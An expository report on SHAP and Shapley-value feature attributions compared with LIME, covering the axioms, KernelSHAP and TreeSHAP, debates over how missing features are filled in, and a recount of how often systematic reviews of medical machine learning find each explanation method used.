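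*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) sets out the axioms behind the rule. Symmetry gives equal credit to two players who add the same amount to every set. The dummy axiom gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to any set. Additivity requires that if a game's payoff is the sum of the payoffs in two other games, each player's credit is the sum of their credits in those two games. Shapley's rule is the only way of dividing the whole payoff that satisfies all three. Without additivity, other divisions are possible, such as giving dummies nothing and splitting the payoff equally among the other players. The two features in the example would then get 25 each.

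### An explanation in the form of a sum

Lundberg and Lee's main idea was to treat an explanation as a small model in its own right. They wrote it as

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ

where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing, and φ₀ is the output with no feature known. For the loan applicant, g = 10 + 30z′₁ + 20z′₂. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that six existing methods already produced explanations of this form. One was LIME. Two others, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass credit backwards through a neural network, and the remaining three used Shapley's formula.

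SHAP's credits must have three properties. Local accuracy means that the baseline φ₀ and the credits add up exactly to the prediction. Missingness means that a feature absent from the case gets no credit. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set of other features as it did before, its credit does not fall. Only Shapley values have all three properties.

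LIME usually fails the first. Suppose it gives the complete application a weight of 1, each version with one feature missing a weight of 0.5, and the empty version a weight of 0.2. Without a penalty, the best-fitting linear model is g = 0 + 34z′₁ + 24z′₂, which predicts 58 for an applicant who scores 60. A reader therefore can't treat LIME's coefficients as shares of the prediction. The mismatch is not obviously a fault, because LIME minimises its error over a whole neighbourhood, and a linear model that must match one point exactly may fit the others less well.

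The uniqueness result applies only once someone has fixed the outputs for every set of features, here 10, 30, 20 and 60. It does not cover how to obtain those outputs, and most of the later disputes about SHAP concern that step.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit this way. In one story, three men earned $5 because their best quiz result was five correct answers. The first man got five right, the second four and the third none. Shapley's rule gives them $3, $2 and nothing. In the other story, a sickness score was 5 with a fever or a cough alone but only 2 with both, and the rule gives each symptom 1. The most common answers, from 52 people for the first story and 30 for the second, agreed better with SHAP than with the competing methods. This is some evidence that people who know the rules of the game find the division natural, but little evidence about whether the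 values help someone understand a model whose rules they don't know.

### The same values from a regression

Using the formula directly soon becomes expensive, since every extra feature doubles the number of sets. Twenty features have 1,048,576 of them. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, KernelSHAP, runs the model on a sample of sets and fits g to the outputs by weighted least squares. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns Shapley values once it drops the penalty and uses one particular set of weights. For M features, the weight of a set is

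π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

where |z′| is the number of features present and C(M, |z′|) is the number of sets of that size. This is the Shapley kernel. For the empty set and the full set the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite, which simply means that g must match both outputs exactly.

In the loan example, this forces φ₀ to be 10 and φ₁ + φ₂ to be 50. The other two sets each have a weight of ½, so the regression minimises

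½(30 − 10 − φ₁)² + ½(20 − 10 − φ₂)²

Replacing φ₂ with 50 − φ₁ turns this into

½(20 − φ₁)² + ½(40 − φ₁)²

which is smallest halfway between 20 and 40, at φ₁ = 30. That leaves φ₂ = 20, as before. The 20 and the 40 are what feature 1 added in the two orders, and least squares has averaged them.

Lundberg and Lee's intuition for the general case is that Shapley values are differences of means, and least squares returns a mean. With more than two features, the easiest way to see why this kernel works is to compare two of them, i and j. Each set T of the other features gives a difference, the output when i joins T minus the output when j does. If the regression's weights depend only on the size of a set, φᵢ − φⱼ is a weighted average of these differences over every T. Shapley's formula also gives a weighted average of them, with weights proportional to |T|! (M − |T| − 2)!. The Shapley kernel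 for a set with one more member than T is proportional to the same expression, so the regression and the formula give the same φᵢ − φⱼ for every pair of features. They also give the same sum of the values, so every individual value is the same.

KernelSHAP's kernel is very different from LIME's. With 20 features, a set that contains only one feature, or all but one, has a weight of 0.05, while a set containing ten has a weight of about one in a million. Nearly empty and nearly full sets get the most weight because they come closest to showing what one feature does on its own. LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the case, so a nearly empty set gets almost none. KernelSHAP is thus local only in the sense that it explains one case, since it doesn't concentrate on inputs that resemble that case.

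Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP with an older method that samples orders of the features. They tested both on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used 3 of 100, and repeated the estimates 200 times at each sample size. KernelSHAP came closer to the true values with fewer runs of the model. Its results still vary from one sample to the next, as LIME's do, but a larger sample brings them closer to the values the formula defines.

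### Shortcuts for particular models

If the features are independent, computing Shapley values for a linear model requires no sampling. A feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the applicant's value minus the average value, with the subtraction done first. Suppose a linear model adds 5 points per missed payment and the average applicant has missed one. An applicant who has missed four gets a credit of 15, and an applicant who has missed one gets zero, although the model uses the feature in the same way for both. LIME without bins would give a slope of 5 for each. A SHAP value can't be read as a slope because it measures how far a feature moved the prediction away from the average.

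For tree models, Lundberg and two colleagues introduced TreeSHAP in 2018. The loan example can show how it works. Suppose the model is a tree that splits first on missed payments and then on low savings. In the training data, 20% of applicants have missed payments, and half of each group has low savings. The leaves are:

| Missed payments | Low savings | Share of training cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
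| Yes | Yes | 10% | 60 |
| Yes | No | 10% | 0 |
| No | Yes | 40% | 10 |
| No | No | 40% | 0 |

When only low savings are known, TreeSHAP follows both branches at the first split, weighting each by its share of the training cases, and only the matching branch at the second. This gives 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20. When only missed payments are known, the output is half of 60 plus half of 0, or 30. When neither is known, it is the average of all four leaves, weighted by their training cases, which is 10. These are the numbers from the start of the section, and TreeSHAP gets them entirely from the tree's leaves and case counts.

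TreeSHAP keeps track of all the feature sets together as it moves down the branches, instead of working through them one at a time. Its running time therefore depends on the size and depth of the tree and does not double with each feature. Because of additivity, it can handle forests and boosted trees by computing the credits for each tree and combining them as the model combines the trees' outputs. It does not sample feature sets at random, fit a regression or use a second model.

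The SHAP software also has explainers for neural networks. Deep SHAP treats a network as a chain of simple components whose SHAP values it can calculate directly. It divides each component's SHAP values by the distance of the inputs from their averages to get multipliers, which behave like slopes. It then combines these multipliers backward through the chain, as the chain rule does with derivatives. The result is approximate for the whole network. A second explainer averages the network's gradients along paths from reference inputs to the case being explained. Both use the network's internals, so they are not model-agnostic, and neither fits a surrogate.

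### What stands in for a missing feature

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so something has to stand in for it. There are two main rules:

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The conditional rule averages the model's output over cases that share the known values. If we know only that an applicant is 20, it fills in the incomes of 20-year-olds. The interventional rule, which some researchers call marginal, keeps the known values and fills in the rest from the whole dataset, so the 20-year-old may get the income of a 50-year-old surgeon. This rule preserves correlations among the missing features, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out, but not their correlations with the known features.

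In the loan example, the two rules give the same result because low savings are equally common among applicants with and without missed payments. When features are correlated, the results can differ sharply. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the model doesn't use x₂, but x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Both features average 0, and both are 1 in the case we want to explain. Under either rule, the output is 0 when neither feature is known and 1 when x₁ is known. Under the conditional rule, the output is also 1 when only x₂ is known, because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1. Whichever feature comes first therefore gets the full credit of 1, and each gets 0.5 on average over the two orders. Under the interventional rule, knowing only x₂ leaves x₁ at its average, so the output stays at 0 and x₁ gets all the credit.

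Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional rule. Because conditional averages are hard to estimate, they approximated them by assuming that the features were independent, which turns the conditional rule into the interventional one. Kumar and colleagues therefore class KernelSHAP as interventional in practice. An analyst who runs KernelSHAP on correlated data gets interventional values rather than the conditional values defined in the 2017 paper.

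The original TreeSHAP is harder to classify. Kumar and colleagues class it as conditional, but they add that it can't give credit to a feature the model ignores, because the trees hold no information about such features. A tree for f = x₁ never splits on x₂, so knowing x₂ does not change which branches the algorithm follows, and x₂ gets zero credit. This is the interventional answer for this example.

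### Which rule is right

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defended the interventional rule with a version of the x₁ example. They distinguished a property of a person from the number entered into the model. A person's income and savings may influence each other, but only the numbers entered cause the model's output, so one can find an input's effect without knowing how the properties are related. The interventional rule does this by setting the input to a value and letting the others vary as they normally would. Under the conditional rule, a feature can receive credit even though the model never uses it.

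That is consistent with the dummy axiom for the conditional game v, in which x₂ adds something because knowing it reveals x₁. But the axiom fails for the model f, which is what most people who see a SHAP chart want to know about. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the approximation in KernelSHAP was right and its stated target wrong, and they warned against trying to "improve" it by estimating conditional averages better. They also noted that the software's tree explainer had by then changed to the interventional rule.

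One argument for the conditional rule is that it can expose indirect discrimination. Suppose a lender's model ignores ethnicity but uses postcodes that largely reveal it. The interventional rule gives ethnicity zero credit, while the conditional rule gives it nonzero credit, which research cited by Kumar and colleagues treats as an advantage. The other argument is that the interventional rule can rely on impossible inputs. Suppose a dataset contains two measurements and a third feature that is their product. Holding the two measurements fixed and drawing the third feature from other records produces combinations in which it no longer equals their product. As with LIME's unrealistic samples, the model's outputs for these combinations may be close to arbitrary, yet they enter the explanation. The researchers who built classifiers that hide their bias from LIME used the same weakness to make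 discriminatory models look fair to KernelSHAP.

With d features, the conditional rule requires 2^d different conditional distributions, which in practice means building another model of the data. The credits also depend on which features the analyst includes. If the loan example gains a third feature that is an exact copy of low savings, formulas derived by Kumar and colleagues show the credit for missed payments rising from 30 to 33.3, even though no applicant's score has changed. Low savings and its copy get 8.3 each, or 16.7 together, compared with 20 for low savings alone before. If the original feature is legally sensitive and the copy isn't, an audit that includes only the sensitive feature and one that includes both will report different amounts of influence.

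*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position: the right way to fill in missing features depends on which features cause which. It counts the total effect of setting a feature, including its effect through other features, and then splits this into a direct and an indirect part. The answers for f = x₁ are then:

| Rule | Output with only x₂ known | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
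| Conditional | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interventional | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the credit for x₂ is entirely indirect. A related proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, drops the symmetry axiom and counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁, this method gives x₂ the full credit of 1 and none to x₁, the only feature the model uses. Both proposals are coherent, but they need causal knowledge that an analyst with a spreadsheet of loan applications seldom has.

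Janzing and colleagues seem to me to have the better argument when the goal is to explain the model rather than the data.

A reader can't tell from a credit of 0.5 for x₂ whether the model uses x₂ or only something correlated with it, which is usually the first thing a developer or auditor needs to know. Proxies matter too, but an auditor can look for them separately by testing how well the model's inputs predict the sensitive feature.

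When two features carry similar information, the interventional rule gives the credit to whichever one the model happened to use. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023), Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues trained four kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack, using ten features from 1,500 UK Biobank participants. The models had similar accuracy, and SHAP gave them the same top three features. But body mass index came last for two of the models, seventh for another and third for the fourth. Correlated features are probably part of the reason, though the models also differ in how they combine their inputs. Either way, a low rank in one model is poor evidence that a feature has little to do with heart attacks.

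### Whether the values measure importance

Kumar and colleagues also raise objections that apply under either rule, including one about models that multiply their inputs. Let f = x₁ · x₂, where the features are independent and both have an average of 0. For a case with x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0.01, the output is 1. If either feature is missing, the average output is 0, so each gets a credit of 0.5. The credit is split evenly whatever the two values are. This makes some sense, because the output depends on having both features. But the equal credits don't show that adding 1 to x₁ raises the output by only 0.01, while adding 1 to x₂ raises it by 100.

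Another objection is that SHAP can mislead people who want to change their result. Suppose a score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, so x gets a credit of +2. She might conclude that raising x would help, but her score is already at its maximum, so any change to x would lower it. A counterfactual explanation would have served her better.

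Kumar and colleagues add that SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the average, which may not be a sensible comparison. If a model gives half its cases 0 and the other half 1, no case scores the average of 0.5. One published response is to choose the comparison deliberately, for example by explaining why a refused bank applicant scored differently from accepted applicants. This makes the question clearer, but the values are still averages over many sets of features and don't correspond to any single action the applicant could take.

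These examples show that Shapley values are a poor way to answer some of the questions people use them for. The values may still correctly measure what the formula defines, and Kumar and colleagues allow that they have a clear interpretation in some narrow settings.

### Irrelevant features with credit

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, made the more fundamental criticism that even exact Shapley values have problems. They found this after comparing the SHAP software's values with exact ones, which are feasible to compute for some simple classifiers, including binary decision trees. The software almost never matched the exact values or their ranking of the features.

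Their logical test counts a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. A set is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. Features that belong to no such set are irrelevant. In one of their examples, a classifier outputs x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1) it outputs 0. The only minimal set that guarantees this output is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so x₃ is irrelevant. But if all eight possible inputs are equally likely, x₃ still gets a Shapley value of +0.125, compared with −0.25 for x₁ and −0.375 for x₂.

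The irrelevant feature at least ranks last in that example. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for Boolean functions with any number of variables, irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones. A model with two features and a numerical output shows how this can happen. Suppose the output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is 0 if x₂ = 1 and 4 if x₂ = 0. For the input (1, 1), x₂ is irrelevant because x₁ = 1 already guarantees an output of 1. The average output over the four possible inputs is 1.5. Fixing x₁ first lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, and fixing x₂ then changes nothing. Fixing x₂ first rules out the 4 and lowers the expected output to 0.5, and fixing x₁ then raises it to 1. The credit for x₁ is the average of −0.5 and +0.5, which is zero, while the credit for x₂ is the average of 0 and −1, which is −0.5.

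SHAP's arithmetic is defensible here. Learning that x₂ = 1 does lower the expected output, and the values describe the path from the average to the prediction, not what guarantees the prediction. The bar chart is harder to defend, because most readers would take a bar of zero to mean that the feature had no effect, when here it decided the output.

The critics have since changed their minds about what causes the failures. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed" and suggested that the formula includes sets of features it should exclude. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) attribute the known failures entirely to the choice of v rather than to Shapley values. They propose new versions of v based on whether the prediction stays the same instead of on its average value.

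A strict version of this idea would give a set of features a value of 1 if fixing them guarantees the prediction and 0 if not. In the two-feature example, x₁ would get 1 and x₂ would get 0. In the Boolean example, x₁ and x₂ would get 0.5 each and x₃ would get 0. This solves the problem but loses a property that many users like about SHAP, because the credits no longer add up to the difference between a score of 60 and an average of 10. Checking whether a set guarantees a prediction can also be very hard for a large model, although Létoffé and colleagues identify families of classifiers for which their values can be computed efficiently. They also offer a modification to the existing software that removes some of the failures with almost no extra computation.

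### Is SHAP a surrogate method?

The argument for calling all of SHAP a surrogate method rests on the additive model g. Lundberg and Lee define an explanation model as "any interpretable approximation of the original model", which is close to a definition of a surrogate. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) describes the result as a very simple model that mimics the original one near the case being explained. KernelSHAP also follows the procedure of a surrogate method, since it alters the input, runs the black box and fits a linear model to the outputs.

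However, the additive form is too weak a test for a surrogate, because any list of credits that adds up to a prediction can be written as a g of this kind, including the arbitrary split of 25 and 25. Lundberg and Lee's class also contains DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which work backwards through the layers of a network. If the form of g is enough to make SHAP a surrogate, those methods are surrogates too, and we can no longer use the word to distinguish fitting a new model from tracing the original one.

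SHAP's g also doesn't have to imitate the black box well. In the LIME example, the classifier gave the review "not bad" a probability of 0.8, against 0.3 for "not", 0.1 for "bad" and 0.5 for an empty review. The Shapley values are 0.25 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad", which add up to 0.8 with the base of 0.5. Used as a surrogate, this g would predict 0.75 for "not" alone and 0.55 for "bad" alone. Its R² over the four inputs is −0.51, which is worse than predicting the average every time. LIME's regression with equal weights gives the same two coefficients, but its intercept is fitted rather than fixed at 0.5, which raises R² to 0.24. Local accuracy holds however badly g fits inputs with only some of the words present, so it can't replace a fidelity check.

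TreeSHAP is the clearest counterexample, since it never fits a surrogate model. Several writers also treat fitting a model as the mark of a surrogate. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) puts LIME and SHAP in the same additive class but notes that LIME gets its weights by fitting a regression and SHAP gets them from Shapley values. Salih and colleagues state in a comparison table that SHAP applies to the model as it is, whereas LIME fits a local surrogate. Sokol and colleagues define surrogate explainers as those that train a readable model on sampled data. Their paper also discusses SHAP, but they called LIME the only available surrogate tool they knew of.

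On this evidence, TreeSHAP and the explainers for linear models and neural networks are not surrogates in the ordinary sense. KernelSHAP is a borderline case. It fits a linear model, g, but only to calculate values that the formula already defines, and an analyst with enough time could get the same values by averaging over orders. The reader looks at the credits and has no reason to predict anything with g, so the narrow count excludes KernelSHAP along with the rest of SHAP. Someone who cares more about the procedure could reasonably include KernelSHAP, but would need to know which explainer each study ran, and can't tell that from a paper that mentions only "SHAP".

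The decision can determine whether surrogates appear to be a minority choice or the dominant one. In a hypothetical set of 100 studies, 60 use SHAP and 25 use LIME, including 10 that use both, and none use other surrogates. The narrow count includes only the 25 LIME studies. If 15 of the studies that use SHAP without LIME ran KernelSHAP, including them raises the count to 40. The broad count includes every study that uses either tool, for a total of 75, because the 10 that use both are counted once.

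## What reviews of published studies count

Caterson, Lewin and Williamson (2024), in *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, found SHAP in 83% of the papers they reviewed. Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, found it in 7% of theirs. Both teams reviewed medical research, but they differed in which papers they included and what they counted as an explanation, which accounts for most of the gap. A percentage from a review is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the reviewers arrived at it.

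### From a search to a percentage

Reviewers begin by searching a database with a search string, a query that returns every record containing certain words. They then apply inclusion rules, such as accepting only English-language studies of real patients, and read the papers that remain. They code each paper by filling in a form that records, among other things, which explanation methods it used. Finally, they divide the number of papers that used a method by some total, the denominator.

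SHAP can look much more or less common depending on which studies are counted. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (Estrella, Capdevila and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 studies that applied machine learning to data on exercise, diet, sleep and stress. Only 22 of them used a dedicated explanation method, and 21 of those used SHAP. SHAP's share is therefore 95% of the studies that used such a method, but 32% of all the studies. The 95% figure describes what researchers choose once they have decided to explain a model, not how often they use SHAP overall.

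Another problem is that some papers use several methods, so a method's share of papers can differ from its share of uses. Caterson and colleagues count how many papers used each method. Their counts add up to 118 for 76 papers, or about one and a half methods per paper. SHAP was used in 63 papers, which is 83% of the papers but 53% of the uses. Because percentages of papers can add up to far more than 100%, SHAP's 83% does not mean that other methods were used in only 17% of papers.

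Overlap matters again when someone wants a total for a family of methods. If a papers use one method and b papers use another, out of n papers altogether, the number that use at least one of them lies between

max(a, b) and min(a + b, n)

Reviewers usually publish a total for each method but not for each combination of methods, so the number of papers that use at least one method in a family can often be given only as a range. For two methods, the number is lowest when every paper that uses the less common method also uses the more common one, and highest when the two groups of papers overlap as little as possible.

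Coding also counts every use of a method equally. For one paper in the health-records sample, a team ran LIME alongside SHAP to see whether the two agreed. That paper adds one to LIME's total, just as a paper that relied on LIME for every conclusion would.

This report can give only ranges for surrogates, because the reviewers count named tools. None of the reviews discussed here gives a total for surrogates as a family or ranks that family first. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a new explanation method, calls LIME and SHAP the most common methods in practice and reports that they have more than 100,000 citations between them.

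Citations are a poor measure of use. A researcher may cite LIME to criticise it, or in an introduction that lists well-known methods. Rawal and colleagues themselves cite LIME and SHAP largely as methods to improve on. An analyst at a bank can also run SHAP every day for years without publishing anything.

### 512 applications from many fields

In *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)*, Saarela and Podgorelec (2024) reviewed 512 journal articles on subjects ranging from cancer diagnosis to faults in oil wells. They searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for articles from January 2021 to February 2024. Each article's title, abstract or keywords had to contain "explainable artificial intelligence" or "XAI", and also a word beginning with "application" or "process".

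The search returned 664 papers. Saarela and Podgorelec dropped 4 that were not in English, 5 that they could not obtain and 143 that did not meet their inclusion criteria. Most of those 143 presented a taxonomy or a new method without applying it to a specific problem. One of the two reviewers filled in a form for each remaining article, and the pair discussed the doubtful cases.

In 79% of the articles, the researchers used only post-hoc explanation. Another 12% used only models that are readable by design, and 9% used both. Most articles gave local explanations, either alone (53%) or combined with global ones (29%). SHAP was the most common local method, followed by LIME. Anchors, the rule-based successor to LIME, was used far less often.

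Researchers often chose SHAP or LIME for tabular data, but for images and other complex data they frequently used Grad-CAM or another method that works with a network's gradients or internal layers. For global explanations that need only a model's inputs and outputs, they usually used partial dependence plots, permutation importance or accumulated local effects, a relative of partial dependence that avoids unrealistic combinations of feature values.

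This is good evidence that SHAP and LIME are the most common local methods across a wide range of fields, but it does not show that they account for most explanations. Saarela and Podgorelec rank the methods in their text without giving percentages, and a method can rank first in a long list while appearing in only a quarter of the papers. The 79% figure does not give the share for SHAP and LIME either, because it covers all post-hoc methods, including surrogates, Grad-CAM and permutation importance.

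The search string also affected which papers the review included. Someone who fits a logistic regression and reads its coefficients has little reason to write "XAI" in the abstract. Saarela and Podgorelec note that decision trees and logistic regression appear in many papers that don't list them as explanation methods. The true share of researchers who rely on readable models must therefore be higher than the review suggests. The search would also miss a paper that prints a SHAP chart but calls it "feature importance" in the abstract. The sample consists of researchers who present their work as explainable AI, and they may well use the best-known named tools more often than their colleagues do.

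Three journals, *IEEE Access*, *Applied Sciences* and *Sensors*, supplied 110 of the 512 articles, so the practices of a few journals strongly affect the results. Saarela and Podgorelec also left out conference papers, which they admit often contain the field's most influential work.

### Recounting the health-records review

Caterson and colleagues set much narrower rules. They accepted only studies that analyzed tabular electronic health records and used a post-hoc, model-agnostic explanation. The 76 publications they kept, out of 3,220, date from February 2017 to June 2023.

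These rules excluded several alternatives to SHAP. The reviewers left out images and model-specific methods, which ruled out Grad-CAM. They also excluded studies that relied only on a readable model or on a random forest's built-in importance scores. The 83% is therefore SHAP's share of the studies that applied a model-agnostic method to tabular patient data. It does not measure how often health researchers choose such methods.

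The review's smaller counts are inconsistent. The methods table gives 8 papers for LIME and 6 for "surrogate models" (meaning global surrogates), but a sentence in the results gives 9 and 7. The count for partial dependence plots is 15, 11 or 8 papers, depending on the passage. The lower figures for LIME and global surrogates are probably right, since more detailed passages repeat them and cite exactly that many papers.

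The narrow count includes LIME and the global surrogates. With the figures from the table, it is 8 papers if every paper that fitted a global surrogate also used LIME, and 14 if no paper used both. With the other pair of figures, the range is 9 to 16. One more paper used a rule-based method that might also belong. With either pair, surrogates in the narrow sense appear in roughly 11% to 21% of the papers, even though the inclusion rules suited them well.

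The broad count is at least 63, because it includes every paper that used SHAP. It could be as high as 76, because the other 13 papers might all have used LIME or a global surrogate. The same 76 papers can therefore support the claim that surrogates are a minority choice or the claim that nearly everyone uses them, depending on whether SHAP counts as a surrogate method.

An intermediate count would include only papers that used KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that fits a regression, but the papers report too little detail for a reader to work out that number. Only KernelSHAP uses LIME's method, though Caterson and colleagues state that researchers calculate SHAP values this way in practice, which would make almost all 63 papers borderline surrogates. In their sample, 51 papers tried XGBoost, a popular program for building boosted trees, and 50 tried random forests. TreeSHAP handles both kinds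 of model without fitting a regression, so many of the 63 papers may have used it. Only one of the papers that used SHAP or LIME reported its settings.

The totals also don't show what researchers used SHAP for. Only 30 of the 63 papers used it to explain individual predictions. The other 33 must have used it to rank features over the whole dataset or to plot how a feature's credit changes with its value. The natural alternative to SHAP is permutation importance for ranking features and partial dependence for the plots. LIME is an alternative mainly for explaining individual predictions, where 30 papers used SHAP and 8 used LIME. That gap of 22 papers is still wide, but it is well under half the gap of 55 in the totals.

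The narrow count is meant to capture cases like one of the global surrogates, in which researchers trained a random forest to diagnose dementia and explained it with a simple decision tree. From the tree, they concluded that a person who failed to name all three animals in a cognitive test had a 95% chance of developing dementia. Strictly, the 95% describes the forest's predictions, not how often such people develop dementia.

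SHAP's lead in this field is recent. According to Caterson and colleagues, an earlier review covering 2009 to 2019 found 42 papers on explainable models for health records, of which only five used post-hoc, model-agnostic methods. Two used LIME, one used a global surrogate and none used SHAP. Three of the five is a majority for the narrow count, but five papers are too few to generalize from. A later survey of work up to 2021 found 71 such papers, 90% of them from 2020 onwards, and by then SHAP was the most common method. The number of papers using LIME and global surrogates rose slowly, while the number using SHAP rose sharply.

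### Images, and a search that named its methods

*Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 studies published between 2020 and 2025: 10 on imaging, 16 on diagnosis and 10 on rehabilitation. SHAP appeared in 21 studies, Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11. Many studies used two or more methods. One applied all three to the same network for classifying kidney scans, so it counts toward all three totals.

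Aravindkumar and colleagues describe the ten imaging studies in enough detail for a recount. Nine used Grad-CAM, four used SHAP and three used LIME. Grad-CAM appears in four of the five studies of brain MRI scans. The fifth combined SHAP and LIME with classical machine-learning models, which lack the neural-network layers that Grad-CAM needs. The narrow count for imaging is therefore 3 out of 10, and the broad count is 5 out of 10 because one of the LIME studies did not use SHAP.

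Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 17 SHAP studies, 8 LIME studies and 3 Grad-CAM studies among the 26 on diagnosis and rehabilitation. A single ranking for all 36 therefore combines two groups in which the order of SHAP and Grad-CAM is reversed. With 20 imaging studies instead of 10, and the same mix of methods, Grad-CAM would have reached 21 and SHAP 25, and with 30, Grad-CAM would have been ahead.

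The broad count for the whole review is 23 to 28 of the 36 studies, or 64% to 78%. It includes the 21 studies that used SHAP and two whose descriptions show that they used LIME without SHAP, one on brain tumours and one on kidney cancer. Four more of LIME's 11 studies (the kidney study, the exception among the brain studies and two on breast cancer) also used SHAP, so they are already counted. The descriptions don't show whether the other five used SHAP, so these add between zero and five to the count. The narrow count is about 11, or 31%, with perhaps a little more for Anchors, which the reviewers mention without giving a total.

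On these figures, LIME trails Grad-CAM by one study, a difference that the reviewers' search method could easily have produced. They used two search strings for imaging. The second accepted a paper if it contained "Grad-CAM", "class activation map", "SHAP" or a general phrase such as "explainable AI", together with a word such as "MRI" or "tumor", but it did not include "LIME" as a search term.

A review can inflate a method's share by including the method's name in its search string. Suppose 100 MRI papers use Grad-CAM and another 100 use LIME. In each group, half the abstracts contain the phrase "explainable AI" and the other half give only the name of the method. A search for "explainable AI" returns 50 papers from each group, so each method has a share of 50%. If the reviewers add "Grad-CAM" as an alternative search term, the search returns all 100 Grad-CAM papers but the same 50 LIME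 papers. Grad-CAM's share rises to 67%, even though equal numbers of papers use the two methods.

SHAP benefits from the same wording. The search strings for diagnosis and rehabilitation named no methods, so the distortion should be confined to imaging. It is unlikely to explain all of the nine-to-three lead there, because Saarela and Podgorelec also found gradient methods common for images, and their search string named no methods. Still, the distortion makes LIME's third place overall unreliable.

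The sample is small for other reasons as well. On Google Scholar, the reviewers looked only at the first 20 results for each query, so the papers they saw there depended on the search engine's ranking. They then tried to obtain 115 full reports and failed to get 31, almost as many as the 36 studies they finally included.

### Searches that did not ask for explanations

The reviews discussed so far included only papers that explained a model, so their denominators leave out researchers who trained a model without explaining it. Estrella and colleagues, and Zaidi and colleagues, instead gathered machine-learning studies on a subject and then checked whether the researchers had explained their models.

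Estrella and colleagues searched three databases of medical, psychological and general research, combining terms for a healthy lifestyle with terms for machine learning. Of the 65 studies they reviewed, 43 used no dedicated explanation method, 21 used SHAP, and one, on obesity, used LIME. The broad count is therefore 22 out of 65 (34%), and the narrow count is 1 out of 65.

Zaidi and colleagues searched six databases for studies of machine learning in palliative care, the care of people with life-limiting illnesses, and found 121 from 2015 to 2026. They coded 60 as using no explanation technique. In the other 61, the most common technique was ranking features by importance, with 45 studies. SHAP appeared in 9, counterfactual explanations in 3, and partial dependence plots, attention maps (which show the parts of an input that a network weighted most heavily) and LIME in one each. The narrow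 count is 1 out of 121, and the broad count is 9 or 10.

Together, the two reviews cover 186 studies, of which two used LIME and 30 used SHAP. Both reviews concern small areas of medicine, so the totals can't be generalized to all of machine learning, but they give some idea of how much the inclusion rule matters. LIME's share is about 1% in these two reviews, which did not require studies to include an explanation, compared with 11% or 12% in the health-records review and about 30% in the 2026 healthcare review.

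The lifestyle and palliative care reviews still differ sharply on SHAP, partly because the reviewers accepted different things as explanations. Zaidi and colleagues counted importance rankings and models that are readable by design, such as logistic regressions with reported coefficients. Of their 61 studies, 23 used such a model. Estrella and colleagues list only SHAP and LIME. However, 45 of their 65 studies used random forests, and the usual software for random forests supplies an importance ranking without extra work, so some of the 43 studies with no listed method may well have reported one.

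If the palliative care review followed the lifestyle review's rule and left out importance rankings and readable models, SHAP would move from a distant second to a clear first, with 9 of the remaining 15 uses. Applying the palliative care rule to lifestyle research would presumably lower SHAP's share from 95% towards 32%, the level it would reach if every study counted as explained.

The label "feature importance" is also loose. Zaidi and colleagues put all 45 studies in one category, which could include a tree model's built-in importance, permutation importance and ranked coefficients. These methods measure different things, and combining them will make the category look more common relative to SHAP than any one of them would alone. The combined category is more useful, though, to a reader who wants to know whether researchers go beyond the importance chart that comes with their software.

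Even the count of 60 studies without an explanation depends on a judgement. Zaidi and colleagues included in the 60 11 studies that used readable models but did not present them as a form of explanation. Under their own coding rule, however, a readable model counts as an explanation if it is the main approach and its coefficients or rules are reported. If all 11 studies met those conditions, the number with an explanation would rise from 61 to 72.

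The reviews also cover different kinds of studies. Estrella and colleagues excluded papers that used only linear or logistic regression, whose coefficients a reader can interpret directly. Zaidi and colleagues kept such papers, and logistic regression was the most common algorithm in their review, with 47 studies. They also included 16 text-mining studies and 4 that clustered patients, while the lifestyle review was limited to models that predict a known outcome. Researchers have less use for SHAP when they can interpret their model directly or have no prediction to explain. The 7% therefore reflects the kind of work done in palliative care as well as the counting rule.

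The table puts the five reviews side by side. The third column shows whether a study had to explain a model to be included.

| Review | Papers | Explanation required | SHAP | LIME | Main alternative | Narrow count | Broad count |
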